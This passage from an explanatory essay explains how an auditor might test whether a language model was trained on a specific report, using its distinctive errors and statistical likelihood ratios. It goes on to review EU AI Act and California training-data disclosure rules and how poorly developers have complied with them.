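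where n is the number of questions, m is the number in each group and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same group. With n = 20, m = 5 and ρ = 1, the effective number is 4. As an approximation, the auditor can raise the ratio to the power 4/20, which reduces it from 930 million to about 62. If ρ is 0.5, the effective number is 6.7 and the ratio is about 980.

A ratio of 62 is still strong evidence. If the odds that the suspect trained on S were 1 to 4 beforehand, they are now 15.5 to 1, or a probability of 94%. But the result also depends on the figure of 0.1, and two mistakes in 20 control answers are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 32%. If the true rate were 0.3, the ratio for all 20 questions would be only about 880, or 3.9 after the same correction for overlap, and the probability would be 49%. Testing more control models with more questions would narrow this range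 and is probably a better use of the auditor's time than asking the suspect the same questions again.

Nothing in these results suggests that the suspect was trained on R. It reproduces 8 of the 40 details found only in R, but the control, which was not trained on R, reproduces 7. On the points where S is wrong, each model gives the true reading four times.

The auditor should check which four points the suspect gets right. A model that has learned most of S's mistakes has fewer chances to guess right. If the suspect had learned S's version of two-thirds of the 20 points and otherwise behaved like the control, it would give about 1.3 true readings on average, so four is more than expected. But if the control gets the same four points right, the true readings are probably easy to guess or available in some other document, and therefore no evidence for R. If the four points are different, the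 auditor should look more closely.

The results don't exclude R either. How strongly a score of 8 out of 40 counts against R depends on how much a model would have learned from it. Judging by the control's score, a model that hasn't seen R has a 7/40 (17.5%) chance of answering such a question correctly. If training on R raised this to 40%, the suspect should have got about 16 right, and its score of 8 would be about 36 times as likely without R as with it. If R appeared only once in the corpus and raised the chance to 20%, a score of 8 would be 1.09 times as likely with R as without it, which is practically no evidence.

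The 36 correct answers about shared details make it less likely that the suspect simply refused to discuss the bridge or misunderstood the questions.

### What would count for R

The best evidence that a model had seen R would be a correct answer on a point where every known derivative is wrong and nobody could guess the truth. Suppose R records that the broken hanger came from a small foundry in Motala, Sweden, while S and every other known derivative name Sheffield. A model that had seen only the derivatives would have no reason to answer "Motala", just as a scribe who copied a separative error could not restore the lost reading.

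The auditor should identify these points in the plan. Suppose there are 12, and a model trained on both R and S gives the true reading with probability 0.2 on each, because copies of S far outnumber R. Suppose also that a model trained without R does so with probability 0.01, through a lucky guess or a derivative that the auditor missed. If the suspect gives three true readings, the likelihood ratio for R, treating the answers as independent, is

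(0.2/0.01)^3 × (0.8/0.99)^9 ≈ 1,200.

A single overlooked document, perhaps a blog post an engineer wrote while consulting R, could explain all three readings. If the three together are only as informative as one, the ratio falls to about 11. If the suspect gives no true readings, the ratio is about 0.08 on the same assumptions, but much closer to 1 if R appeared too rarely for the model to learn it well.

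Rare replies may also reveal R's version. If the auditor asks the same question 100 times and the model mentions Sheffield 95 times and Motala five times, the Motala replies would be one useful piece of evidence, provided the control models never mentioned Motala.

### Complications in deployed systems

No search can find every document derived from R, so the auditor can show at most that a model trained on R or on some document that preserves the same details. A control model trained on a broad web crawl helps, because its training data may include a derivative that the search missed. If the control also answers "Motala", the auditor should discard the question.

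Web search is easier to deal with. The auditor should use a version of the model without it, and confirm that search is off by asking about an event from the previous day. Zhang and colleagues' test still worked with retrieved passages in the prompt, but those passages came from a general collection of reading-comprehension texts. A system that retrieves R or S itself would be much harder to test.

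Developers continue to train models after the initial stage, partly to make their answers more accurate. If a model learned 34 from S and later training taught it 43, it would look less like a model trained on S and more like one trained on R. Well-known mistakes are the most likely to be corrected this way, so obscure ones make better questions. If older versions of the model are available, the auditor can also check whether the answer changed. For open models, the version from before the later training is often public.

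Models may also refuse to recite text that could be under copyright. Short factual questions should cause fewer refusals than requests for whole passages, but the auditor should still count refusals separately. Suppose 12 of the suspect's 32 failures on details found only in R were refusals. Its score would be 20% (8 of 40) if refusals counted as wrong answers and 29% (8 of 28) if they were excluded. Counting unreadable replies as mismatches, as Zhang and colleagues do, is cautious when the aim is to show a connection, but the same rule would favour the developer in an audit that might clear them of having used R.

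AI-written training text is probably the hardest complication to resolve. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company generated training data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, and specialised internal and third-party models. If one of these models had learned from S or R, it could have passed S's mistakes or R's details to GPT-6 Astra in text that no outsider can search. Hohensinner and colleagues warn that a model can pass on proprietary material that its developers never meant to include. OpenAI may also train on ChatGPT conversations, depending on users' settings, so R could have entered the corpus when someone pasted in a chapter and asked for a summary.

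An auditor can check whether the older models already made the same 14 mistakes, although a web page that both generations trained on could also explain a match.

Given these uncertainties, an audit should not be the only basis for an accusation. Zhang and colleagues say the same about their own test and recommend reading its scores alongside licences, development records and other technical evidence.

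### What the European summaries disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models on the market before then have until 2 August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) specifies what the summary must contain. The table compares some of its main requirements with OpenAI's entries for GPT-6 Astra.

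| What the template requires | What OpenAI disclosed |
|---|---|
| Amount of text, in one of three ranges | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Names of public datasets that supply over 3% of the public data of any one type, such as text or images | Common Crawl |
| Names of the top 10% of websites crawled, by amount of content | Kinds of site, such as "legal and government resources", but no names |
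| Whether the developer licensed data from rightsholders | "Other", with a note about partnerships |
| Models on the market that generated training data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 |

This doesn't tell an auditor whether R was in the corpus, because R is one of millions of government documents. The size ranges don't help much either. In the 11 summaries that the blogger Maynard compared, a model with three billion parameters fell in the same range as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

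Even a complete summary would not settle the question, because the template does not ask developers to list individual works. It also leaves out documents that a system looks up while answering, unless the model learns from them. The Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they trained on material from a particular website. The commission of inquiry could ask about its own site, but developers don't have to answer, and a "no" would not rule out training on copies of R from other sites.

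Compliance has been poor. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored five documents for other models on up to 242 points. The Swiss model Apertus scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33% and 25%, although Microsoft had not labelled its document as the required summary. An auditor who uses Phi-4 as a control, as Cooper and colleagues did, therefore has to rely largely on Microsoft's own description of the model's training data.

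More developers had published summaries by August. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most earned a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. No developer listed the websites it crawled. Most named well-known datasets such as Common Crawl but didn't say which version they had used. An auditor who knew the version could check whether the crawl had collected R. Finding R there would not prove that the model trained on it, since developers filter crawled text heavily. If R were missing, the model could still have trained on it, because developers may have other sources. OpenAI, for example, also runs its own crawler and obtains private datasets.

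The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can check whether a developer has filled in the form properly, but it will not check whether a particular work was in the training data. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the authorities asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, and contacted developers that had not published a summary. In November, an open letter urged the EU to follow up its requests with evaluations and fines (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

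### California's law and open corpora

California's disclosure law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to describe the sources of their training data, when they collected it, whether collection continues, and whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026). Like the European rules, it requires a summary of datasets rather than a list of works, so an auditor could learn that a corpus contains government reports, but probably not whether R is one of them.

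The developer xAI sued to block the law on constitutional grounds. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it while the case continued. As the law firm Jones Walker points out, he found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not rule that the law was constitutional. xAI appealed, and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* lists a schedule for written arguments that ran until late July. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports California's reply that the law only requires factual information that helps consumers choose between products.

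The auditor can search for R itself only if the corpus is open. The search should use distinctive phrases from several chapters as well as the title, because the corpus may contain only part of the report, or a bad scan with a garbled first page. It should also cover the data from every stage of training, including any AI-written text. If R is missing, the auditor can search for the details that only R was thought to contain. If one turns up in another document, the collation missed a derivative of R, and the auditor can remove the question about that detail before testing a closed model.
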